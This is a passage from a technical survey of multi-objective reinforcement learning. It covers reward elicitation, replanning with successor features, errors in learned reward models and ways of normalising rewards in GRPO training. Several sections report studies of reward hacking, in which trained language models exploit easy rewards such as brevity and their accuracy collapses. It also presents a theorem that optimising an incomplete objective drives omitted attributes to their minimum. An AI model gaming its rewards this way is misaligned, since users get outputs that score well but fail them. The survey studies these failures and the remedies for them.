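Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier built a method of asking questions around minimax regret. In their setting, the unknown numbers are the rewards for particular actions in particular states. This has the same mathematical form as the weights problem, because, as Weng shows, an unknown reward value acts as a weight on the number of times a plan earns it. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start with an upper and a lower bound on every reward and repeat three steps:

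1. The planner finds the policy with the smallest worst regret, together with the rewards and the rival policy that make its regret largest.
2. It asks whether one particular reward is above a certain value.
3. It narrows the bounds on that reward and plans again, until the worst regret is small enough.

A planner can ask about the reward with the widest bounds. Regan and Boutilier also consider how often the current policy or its rival would earn that reward, so the planner doesn't ask about an uncertain reward in a state that neither policy visits.

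In tests with simulated users, the planner found near-optimal policies without knowing every reward precisely. The planner's questions might be harder for a person to answer than for a simulated user. With hard bounds, one wrong answer can also permanently exclude the true reward. An agent that updates probabilities with Bayes' rule can recover from such a mistake.

Computing regret is slow because the planner has to consider every possible reward function and every rival policy. A later paper by Regan and Boutilier, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, restricts the rivals to policies that are optimal for at least one possible reward function. When only the weights are uncertain, these are the policies in the convex hull. There are usually too many to list, so their *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* keeps a partial list and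 adds or removes policies as the answers arrive. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) simplifies the questions when each reward is a sum of separate attributes, and tests the method on computer management and assistive technology.

Evidence from human users is scarcer. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an interface that lets people explore many robot behaviours and compare groups of them. An algorithm suggests comparisons, but users can also look for their own, which they did about a third of the time in the study. With equal time for feedback, policies trained with this interface earned an average true reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for an interface that showed one pair at a time, and were better in seven of ten sessions.

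These results are encouraging but not conclusive. If the interfaces were equally good, one or the other would win at least seven of ten sessions about a third of the time. One policy earned more than 2,500, and if the average covers ten sessions, the other nine averaged at most about 880. Nearly all the expert users also gave more answers with the new interface, so the gain may come partly from the number of comparisons rather than their quality. The participants were teaching a reward, so the study doesn't test whether the interface would help people state weights between known objectives.

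### Replanning when the weights change

Hayes and colleagues give people changing their minds as one reason to keep objectives separate. An agent with a convex coverage set can stay in service and switch to the policy for the new weights. But switching can be expensive. In their example of military purchasing, a truck may take a week to build and a submarine more than ten years. A government that changes its priorities halfway may have to pay for cancelled orders, retrain its staff and have unbalanced forces in the meantime. An agent that switches during a run should therefore compare policies by their expected returns from its current state, not from the start of the run.

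Successor features make that comparison cheap. A feature is any quantity that the agent collects at each step, such as the reward for one objective. For each stored policy π, the agent learns

**ψ**(s, a) = average of **φ**₀ + γ**φ**₁ + γ²**φ**₂ + …

where **φ**₀, **φ**₁ and so on are the feature vectors it receives after taking action a in state s and then following π. If the user's reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of that action is **w** · **ψ**(s, a). When her weights change, the agent only has to replace **w**, as *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains in its survey of methods that adapt to new tasks without further training. If the features are the objectives' own rewards, **ψ** is the same as a multi-objective value function.

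The agent can also combine its stored policies. Generalised policy improvement scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score. It repeats this in each state, so it may follow different policies at different points. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) states that the combined policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as every stored policy for the new weights, but isn't necessarily the best possible.

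A robot at a depot illustrates both halves of the guarantee. It can do a local job worth (6, 6), or drive to a yard and choose a job worth (10, 0), (0, 10) or (8, 8). It has stored two policies, one trained only on the first objective and one only on the second. Both drive to the yard, where the first chooses (10, 0) and the second chooses (0, 10). If the user weights the objectives equally, each policy is worth 5. At the depot, the robot compares 6 for the local job with 5 for the yard and takes the local job. This beats both stored policies but misses (8, 8), which is worth 8. The robot would choose (8, 8) if it were already at the yard, but at the depot it considers only what the stored policies would do after driving there.

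Storing a third policy, trained on equal weights, would fix this. A full convex coverage set fixes it for all weights, but Alegre and colleagues note that the set often grows exponentially with the number of features. They instead use the option keyboard, in which a learned meta-policy can choose different weights in each state. At the depot, it can put all the weight on the first objective, so that the yard scores 10 and the local job 6. At the yard, it can switch to equal weights and choose (8, 8), which gives the robot the best plan using only the two policies it already had.

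To decide which policies to store, their algorithm starts with one and trains the meta-policy on it. It then looks for weights at which the combination still isn't optimal, trains a new policy for one of them, and removes any stored policy that has become redundant. It stops when it finds no more such weights. Alegre and colleagues prove that the result is optimal for every weighted sum, with no more stored policies than a convex coverage set. In their experiments, the advantage over methods based on generalised policy improvement grew with the number of features. To store fewer policies, however, the agent also has to train a meta-policy that works for all the weights.

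A different solution is to train one network that takes the weights as an input, like the hypernetwork in MO-Playground. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) is a recent example. The network can respond to new weights immediately, but if it learned some weightings poorly, its policy for them may be worse than its policy for neighbouring weights. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) studies how many simulated transitions an agent needs to be accurate for all weights simultaneously, but only in problems small enough to list every state.

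| What the agent stores | What it can promise for new weights |
|---|---|
| Convex coverage set | the best policy for any weighted sum |
| Some policies with successor features | at least as good as each stored policy |
| Option keyboard with a well-chosen set of policies | the best policy for any weighted sum |
| One network that takes weights as input | no general guarantee |

All these promises assume that the agent has learned its policies and values accurately.

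### Why a new non-linear utility is harder

Successor features depend on weighted sums because they store averages. For an even mixture of (9, 1) and (1, 9), they store (5, 5). This average is enough to score the mixture for any weights, or for any utility under SER, but not for a non-linear utility under ESR. With a non-linear utility under SER, the agent can pick the best of its stored policies but can't safely improve on them one action at a time, because the value of an action depends on what the agent does in its other runs.

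Mertens and colleagues point out one exception. If the user applies a non-linear utility to each step's rewards, the agent can treat that utility as an extra feature with a weight of one. The designer has to add this feature before training, so it doesn't help a user who thinks of a new utility afterwards. Alegre and colleagues prove that the option keyboard can also solve some classes of non-linear task optimally, because its weights can vary from state to state.

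*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) takes a more general approach, in which the user's goal can be any smooth function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. An ordinary reward is the special case in which the function is a weighted sum of those frequencies. The average return on each objective is also such a sum, so the method can handle any smooth utility of average returns, which includes much of the scalarised expected returns (SER) setting. It doesn't handle expected scalarised returns (ESR) in general, because the frequencies don't include information about which rewards occurred together in the same run. Adding the rewards accumulated so far to the state would restore that information.

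Bagatella and colleagues build on forward-backward representations, which learn a family of policies from recorded behaviour without rewards. Each policy has a code, which is a short list of numbers, and the agent can compute the right code for any ordinary reward. However, these policies may all be deterministic, and some goals require randomness. If an agent has one state and two actions and must use both equally often, no deterministic policy succeeds. Bagatella and colleagues therefore reward randomness during training, so that the family ranges from completely random to nearly deterministic policies. When a user supplies a new utility, the agent tries many codes, estimates the visit frequencies each would produce, and keeps the one with the highest utility.

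A sufficiently rich family of policies provably contains one as close to the best as desired, but the search isn't guaranteed to find it. In a simple simulated environment with seven kinds of task, the agent tried 1,024 codes per task and averaged 0.89, compared with 0.68 for the older method. Both methods used a separate generative model to estimate visit frequencies. Without that model, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.54.

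The methods tied on ordinary rewards, and the new method gained most on tasks where randomness helps, such as exploration, where it scored 0.90 against 0.37. On the task with a constraint, which is closest to a trade-off between objectives, it scored 0.65 against zero, but with a margin of error of 0.52 across three training runs. Tests on more complex simulated bodies covered only exploration and imitation, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would balance a user's competing objectives.

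### Acting without observed rewards

An agent that follows a weighted sum can work without seeing rewards after training, because its best action depends only on the current state. With a non-linear utility, it usually needs the augmented state, which includes the rewards received so far. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent that needs this state must keep receiving rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning. They say researchers overlooked this because most of them study how agents perform during training.

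An agent in a video game or in online trading can still observe its rewards after training, but a physical robot may not be able to. Researchers have trained robots to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids, using thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers to measure success. A robot with one objective doesn't need that equipment after training, but a robot that tracks its past rewards does. If a reward sensor fails, that robot can no longer follow its policy properly, even though it can still detect where it is. A robot trained in a simulator has the same problem if its rewards depend on internal variables that no real sensor measures.

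Vamplew and Foale propose using a reward model when the agent can no longer observe its rewards. This model is easier to fit than most reward models because the training runs contain the true rewards, so nobody has to infer them from comparisons. Under SER with random rewards, the model's estimates can be exactly what the agent needs, since earlier work by Vamplew and others recommends tracking expected rewards rather than actual ones. Under ESR, the actual rewards matter, so replacing them with the model's averages can change which policy is best.

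Their example extends the one in which the agent receives an opening reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) by chance, then chooses between the same two rewards. Now the agent can skip this gamble and take a safe route that always returns (3, 3). Its utility is still the lower of its two totals. If it can see the opening reward, it should gamble and then choose the other reward, for a utility of 4.

Suppose the agent learns this policy and then can no longer observe its rewards. After the gamble, the reward model outputs (2, 2), the average of the two possibilities. The agent never encountered this total in training. Whatever it chooses next, its utility averages 2, the same as for an agent without memory. An agent trained on the model's outputs would have expected totals of (6, 2) or (2, 6) from the gamble, and would have taken the safe route for a utility of 3. Vamplew and Foale conclude that if designers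 know the rewards will be unavailable later, they should train the agent on the reward model from the start.

That advice doesn't always work. Suppose the gamble also offers a second reward of (2, 2). The reward model now predicts a total of (4, 4), so an agent trained on it expects a utility of 4 and gambles. The real total is either (6, 2) or (2, 6), which has a utility of only 2, so the safe route would have been better. The agent should use the model's predictions as its memory, because it won't see the true rewards after training, but its designers should score the training runs with the true rewards. It would then learn to take the safe route. Vamplew and Foale make a related suggestion. They compare past rewards to privileged information, which an agent can use during training but not afterwards, and suggest adapting methods from research on learning with such information.

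When objectives are learned from feedback, there may never have been true rewards to lose. This makes deployment easier in one way. The reward model that Mu and colleagues use needs only a state and an action, so it can keep running wherever the agent can observe both. The agent also trained on totals of that model's predicted rewards, so its memory looks the same in deployment as it did in training.

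But designers can't use true rewards to check those totals or score the training runs. If the model doesn't observe a chance event that matters to the user, it may output an average, like the (2, 2) above, without anyone noticing. People's judgements of finished runs are the best substitute for true rewards, provided those people saw what happened. An undetermined constant can also mislead the agent partway through a run. If it adds 0.1 per step to the safety reward, the agent's running safety total will be 5 points too high after 50 steps. An agent that tries to raise its lowest total may then turn to speed too early.

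If the reward model is updated during deployment, a running total would mix rewards from the old model and the new one. The agent should recompute the total from its recorded steps, as LEMUR does when it relabels stored experience. The agent may also need a new policy, because the old one learned to respond to the old model's totals.

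## How do errors in learned objectives distort a balanced plan?

A reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons will score some plans incorrectly. Even if its errors are small and random, they don't cancel out, because an agent that picks the plan with the highest estimated score tends to pick one whose score is too high. The rule for combining objectives affects how large this error becomes and which plans it favors.

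The figures in the next two subsections come from illustrative calculations, not experiments. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

### Picking the plan that looks best

Suppose ten plans have the same true value on each of two objectives, and an agent picks the one with the highest estimated sum. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the error in each sum has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of ten normal draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent overrates its chosen plan by an average of 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. Each estimate is unbiased, so this overestimate comes entirely from choosing the highest sum. It rises to about 3.5 with 100 plans. If both reward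 models make exactly the same errors, the overestimate for ten plans rises to 3.1.

Computing a Pareto front doesn't avoid this problem. The ten plans are tied, but on average only about three of them look undominated. The plan with the highest estimate on the first objective is about 1.54 worse on that objective than it looks, while its estimate on the second is right on average. The reverse holds for the plan that looks best on the second objective. A user studying this front sees a trade-off that doesn't exist. The estimated hypervolume is also too large on average, because underrated plans drop behind the front and don't offset the overrated ones. With three objectives, about five of the ten plans look undominated.

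An overrated plan may still be the right choice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for how much of a plan's apparent advantage is real when plans differ in true value. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, that share is the variance of the true values divided by the total variance. When the two variances are equal, a plan that looks four points better than average is really about two points better. To get an unbiased score for the chosen plan, a designer can rate it again with a second reward model whose errors are independent of the first model's.

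### How the criterion changes the error

The next table shows how errors accumulate along a plan. The first two criteria are sums over steps, and the third is the highest risk at any step. The table assumes all steps are equally risky.

| Steps | Sum, if every step is overrated by 0.1 | Sum, typical size of independent errors | Highest risk, average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
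| 100 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 3.2 |

The total error from a constant bias grows in proportion to the length of the plan, while the total from independent errors grows only with its square root. Reward models often make similar mistakes in similar states, so the total error in a long plan through unfamiliar states may be closer to the column with constant bias.

Independent errors make a long sum less certain without biasing it, but they bias the highest risk upward because the planner takes the largest of many noisy estimates. A route with 100 junctions therefore looks about one standard error more dangerous than a route with ten, even if every junction is equally safe, so the robot will avoid long routes without good reason. This bias nearly disappears if one junction is far more dangerous than the others, since that junction then determines the maximum.

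Taking the minimum of two objectives has the opposite effect. If a plan is truly worth (4, 4), the lower of its two estimates averages 3.44, which is 0.56 too low. A plan worth (3.8, 10) has a lower true minimum, but its estimated minimum averages 3.8, because errors are very unlikely to make its second objective the lower one. More often than not, the planner will rank the lopsided plan first, although users choose this rule to favour balance. Selecting the plan with the highest estimate pushes the error upward. If the planner picks the best of ten plans that are all worth (4, 4), it overrates the winner's minimum by about 0.7.

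### When a higher score means a worse result

If a score's errors are normally distributed and don't depend on the plan's true value, a higher score still means a better plan on average. But if training optimises a learned objective too hard, the score can keep rising while the true results get worse, which is called overoptimisation.

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores, which they called the gold scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of its comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell.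 For the second method, called best-of-n, it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's behaviour. (It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to 60,000.

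They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Larger proxies and more comparisons helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The experiments used GPT-3 models with one objective and error-free labels, so the results don't include the effects of mistakes by human judges. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The fitted reward approaches the true one as comparisons accumulate, but overoptimisation occurs when comparisons are limited.

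### Experiments with several objectives

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to rewards composed of several simpler reward models. Each component has a point beyond which raising its score no longer improves the result. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between components significantly affects where these points lie, so a designer can't safely measure each component alone. Their method sets a limit for each component and adjusts its weight during training to keep it within its useful range, which improved performance in their evaluation.

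The scale of each reward can also determine which objective training optimises. *MO-GRPO* (2025) studies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When scores from several reward models were added, GRPO tended to optimise the scores that varied most and ignore the others. In translation, for example, it optimised readability rather than consistency with the original text. The paper's proposed method normalises each objective's scores before adding them.

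Normalising doesn't help if one objective is easier to satisfy. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse a model with two strategies. In one of their settings, we can think of these as guessing the answer to a maths question and working it out. A guess is always short and is right 10 per cent of the time. A worked solution is right 91 per cent of the time and short 10 per cent of the time. If a correct answer and a short answer each earn one point, guessing averages 1.10 points and working it out averages 1.01. They prove that, in this simplified model, GRPO's average updates lead to guessing from any starting point, even if the model begins by mostly working out its answers.

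They tested this on language models. Correctness was the main reward, and they added either a reward for answers under 200 tokens (word fragments) or a deliberately flawed reward for negative answers. The table shows how often a four-billion-parameter model solved a problem at least once in four attempts.

| Training rule | Solved, with brevity reward (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Solved, with negative-answer reward (%) |
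|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4 | 310 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 22.0 | 9 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 other reward | 21.3 | 9 | 61.6 |
| Minimum | 21.9 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Limits with adjustable weights | 22.2 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Other reward counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1 | 175 | 63.2 |

Using the minimum of the two rewards fails for brevity because a correct but long answer gets no reward, while a bare guess sometimes gets the full reward. Combining correctness with a small weight on the other reward worked for negative answers on this model, but a smaller model trained that way solved only 4 per cent of problems, compared with 48.1 per cent when correctness was the only reward.

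Li and colleagues' own rule, the last in the table, gives a wrong answer no points, a correct long answer half a point and a correct short answer one point. To decide which reward should take priority, they briefly train the model on each reward separately and choose the one that changes its behaviour least. They chose correctness this way in every test, but acknowledge that a small change in behaviour doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what users want. The rewards in these tests were exact checks, not fitted models, so the failures came from how the rewards were combined. A learned main objective could still be overoptimised under this rule.

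*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse. The total reward was the sum of scores for accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, it rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The paper's remedy raises the weights of objectives that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. Training with this method gave an average accuracy of 60.7 per cent on three maths tests, compared with 37.5 per cent for fixed weights and 55.9 per cent before training.

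Yuan and colleagues also tested learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Fixed weights averaged 78.9 points and adaptive weights 79.5, a small difference they attribute partly to the strong correlation between the three scores. But the same reward model supplied the scores in training and in the final test, so the experiment couldn't detect overoptimisation of that model.

### Objectives that nobody listed

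A planner can also fail because an objective is missing. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Limited resources prevent the robot from improving every attribute at once. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an included attribute.

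The same argument applies to every plan on a Pareto front over the listed objectives. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, another plan could improve a listed objective without making any other listed objective worse. Letting the user choose from the front therefore doesn't protect an omitted attribute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in its objective. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and no value can fall below zero. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a total value of 16. As it shifts resources to the first two attributes, the total rises to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). The total then falls to about 14.1, less than at the start, when the first two attributes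 are each about 7.1 and the others are zero. The system's own score, which counts only the first two attributes, never falls during this process.

In this example, the floor of zero limits the damage. The main theorem says that optimising any incomplete objective eventually makes the person as badly off as one cares to specify, provided two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is typically the case when further gains in an attribute are worth less and less or cost more and more.
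- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough for its loss to outweigh the gains.

The first condition fails, for example, if an extra unit of speed is always worth twice as much as the unit of comfort given up for it. A robot that optimises only speed then keeps making its user better off. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises without limit, so it doesn't show how much harm modest optimisation would do.

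Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any improvement in a suitable listed objective is a real improvement. This is difficult because it requires protecting attributes that nobody has described. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective so that it covers the attributes that currently offer the most value for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, the two listed attributes are the right ones at the start, but she should revise the objective at (5, 5, 5, 5). Revising is guaranteed to help only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to her revisions and never sacrifices an omitted attribute without benefiting a listed one. Without the second assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

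### How well do the remedies work?

*Ensembles.* Averaging several reward models for the same objective reduces the errors they don't share. In the example with ten plans and two objectives, four independent models per objective halve the overrating from 2.2 to 1.1. But if the models for each objective share half their error variance, four models reduce the overrating only to 1.7, and adding more can't bring it below 1.5. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) reports a benefit from ensembles. Li and colleagues cite later evidence that ensembles don't eliminate overoptimisation, because their members share systematic errors. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), other researchers found that ensembles built with LoRA, which adds small trainable components to a network, resisted overoptimisation better than ensembles of linear layers.

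An agent can make its estimates more pessimistic by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each one. Suppose a familiar plan scores 5 with a standard error of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one scores 6 with a standard error of 2. After subtracting one standard error, the familiar plan scores 4.5 and the unfamiliar one scores 4. This protects against overrated plans but also rules out some good ones. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to be pessimistic. The reward model has to fit people's comparisons while giving low scores to the answers a policy would choose. Training can fail to converge when the policy faces a different reward model each time, so the paper derives the policy from rejection sampling, which generates several answers and selects among them.

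*Limits on each objective.* Moskovitz and colleagues got a positive result with limits, but limits failed in the maths tests, where Li and colleagues adapted the method to other rewards. The tests show that limits don't protect the main objective in every setting, though they don't refute the original result. Limits are also hard to choose, because someone has to know when the true result starts to decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single learned reward. It finds the limit by training several agents without restraint, comparing their scores with a gold model, and taking the most cautious value. Moskovitz and colleagues propose finding the limits during a single run, which saves training but still requires a trustworthy evaluation.

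Designers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point, where the reward model is more reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting point, the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that strong optimisation against an imperfect reward eventually harms true quality. Limiting distance can also remove useful trade-offs. For example, if all the recorded drives were fast, the policy must stay close to fast driving even when its user wants a calmer ride.

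People can compare samples of the agent's new behaviour during training, which gives the reward model data on the plans the agent now prefers. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d). Splitting the same distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The extra rounds also wouldn't reduce the selection of lucky errors.

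LEMUR outperforms MORAL, whose reward models stay fixed. Fresh feedback may explain some of this lead, but the two methods also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would give LEMUR the same number of comparisons all at once. Updating the reward models also can't correct a poor choice of benchmark. On the drawer task, Adikari and colleagues report that the fair preference-based method earned reasonable true returns for progress and effort but failed to close the drawer.

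### Do more objectives make an agent safer?

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that scoring several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, makes it harder for a poor answer to get a high score, because the policy has to do well on all of them. Image-generation results in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) give this some support. A model trained only to include the requested objects produced simplified pictures with missing backgrounds. Adding a reward for human preference delayed this problem and made it less severe. With long enough training, such shortcuts could still take over, and the paper recommends stopping early.

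The argument assumes that a bad plan is accepted only if every reward model overrates it. Suppose a bad plan passes a reward model's safety check only if that model overrates it by at least two standard errors. Among 10,000 bad plans, about 228 would pass one such check, but only about five would pass two independent ones. If the two models make the same errors, the second check removes none of the 228. If the planner adds the scores instead of requiring the plan to pass both checks, one very large error can be enough to make it choose a bad plan.

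The objection to adding learned objectives is that each one gives the agent another target to exploit. When Li and colleagues rewarded a model for an equally weighted sum of correctness, brevity and negative answers, it exploited the easier rewards for brevity and negative answers, and correctness fell sharply. Extra objectives may also be less accurate. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* notes that multi-attribute reward models often score answers less well than single-objective ones, which can learn from larger and cheaper sets of comparisons.

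Adding an objective can improve or worsen the choice of plan, depending on how accurately the objective is estimated and how much weight it gets. Suppose a user cares equally about speed and comfort, and the true values of both vary across ten plans with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in estimated speed also have a standard deviation of 1. Under the same assumptions as before, choosing by estimated speed alone gives her a plan whose true total is, on average, 1.09 above that of a random plan. If comfort is estimated equally well, choosing by the sum of the two estimates raises this to 1.54. But if the errors in comfort are three times as large as those in speed, choosing by the sum gives only 0.89, so she would do better to ignore comfort. Discounting each estimate according to its reliability gives comfort a fifth of the weight of speed and raises the figure to 1.19, which is better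 than using speed alone.

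## How do language-model agents balance several objectives over many steps?

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, often letting it run code or use other tools between calls. Its users have conflicting objectives too. Someone who asks a coding agent to repair a program may want a correct repair, a low cost and no changes to unrelated files. People can balance such objectives when they train the model, search over possible answers or procedures, or write the instructions for a task. The evidence below is strongest for training, and most of it comes from benchmarks in which the model gives a single reply.

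### What training loses when it adds the rewards first

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method from the previous section, gives attempt i in a group, with reward rᵢ, an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's average reward) ÷ (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When there are several objectives, designers usually add the rewards and compute the advantage from the total.

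Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show how normalizing the total reward loses information, using the simplest case of two attempts and two rewards of 0 or 1. If one attempt earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and if the other earns both, they are 0 and 2. The gap doubles, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same in both cases.

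| Rewards of the two attempts | GRPO | GRPO without the division | Each reward normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Removing the division from GRPO is simple, but it can keep a model from learning part of its task. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model without the division to call software tools, it never learned the required output format, whereas a model trained with ordinary GRPO produced that format 76 per cent of the time. According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), the division acts as an adaptive step size, so removing it also changes how far each update moves the model.

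### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, computes a separate advantage for each reward and adds them together. It then rescales the sums across the whole training batch so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. *MO-GRPO* leaves out this rescaling, and its analysis shows how strongly the more variable reward dominates without separate normalisation. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, GRPO's advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. Separate normalisation makes both correlations 0.71. It also makes the ranking of attempts independent of each reward's units, which helps when the rewards come from fitted models whose scales are arbitrary.

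MO-GRPO's tests included training a three-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Japanese. Training with GRPO raised the model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the GRPO-trained model had stopped using Japanese characters. Training with MO-GRPO raised readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A separate language-model judge preferred the MO-GRPO-trained model's translations to the original model's 69 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the GRPO-trained model's.

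GDPO's gains were smaller. In the tool-calling tests, it raised average accuracy over five runs from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 39.2 to 40.9 per cent for one with three billion. On programming problems with three rewards, its pass rates were about the same as GRPO's, but its programs had fewer bugs. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, 2.5 per cent of GDPO's programs failed to compile or crashed, compared with 3.9 per cent of GRPO's.

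Another paper, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), found that GDPO had almost no general advantage over GRPO. The group trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards. On average over four benchmarks, GDPO beat GRPO by 1.6 points with the largest model, and the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other at the other three sizes.

Separate normalisation also changes how much each objective counts relative to the others, which a designer who chose equal weights may not want. Suppose four attempts earn (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.5. Separate normalisation gives the first attempt 0.63 and the next two 0.37, because the first reward is rarer in this group. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that attempts with equal totals can receive different advantages under separate normalisation but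 never under GRPO. A reward that half of all attempts earn has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that a hundredth of them earn has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a point of the rarer reward counts five times as much.

GDPO also doesn't recover all the information lost when rewards are added together. Liu and colleagues give an example with three attempts, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). All the totals are 1, so GRPO learns nothing. They say that GDPO yields non-zero advantages here. It does for each reward separately, but by their own formula the two sets cancel exactly when added with equal weights. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more broadly that normalising rewards separately still weights them implicitly, so conflicting objectives still interfere with each other when they update one model.

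Hu and colleagues' method, CorrGRPO, keeps the total and changes only the divisor, which it computes from the correlations between rewards instead of their variances. In their example, one of three rewards accounts for 91 per cent of GRPO's divisor (before the square root) because its numbers are larger. The new divisor is the same for every attempt in a group, so it changes how strongly each prompt counts but not which attempts training favours. Even so, their largest model solved 24.1 per cent of 228 LeetCode problems with CorrGRPO, against 15.8 per cent with GRPO and 16.2 per cent with GDPO. With the smaller models, CorrGRPO beat the better of the other two methods by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

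### When weights don't do what the designer intended

Changing the weights on objectives may have little effect if one objective is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. With both training methods, GRPO and GDPO, the model first learned to be brief while its accuracy fell. Cutting the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

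Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct worked better, as Li and colleagues also found. The table shows the results on AIME.

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Answers over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, brevity always rewarded | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, brevity always rewarded | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, brevity rewarded if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, brevity rewarded if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

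Only the last combination was more accurate than the original model. Under this rule, lowering the weight also steadily increased the share of over-long answers, so the weight could be used to control length.

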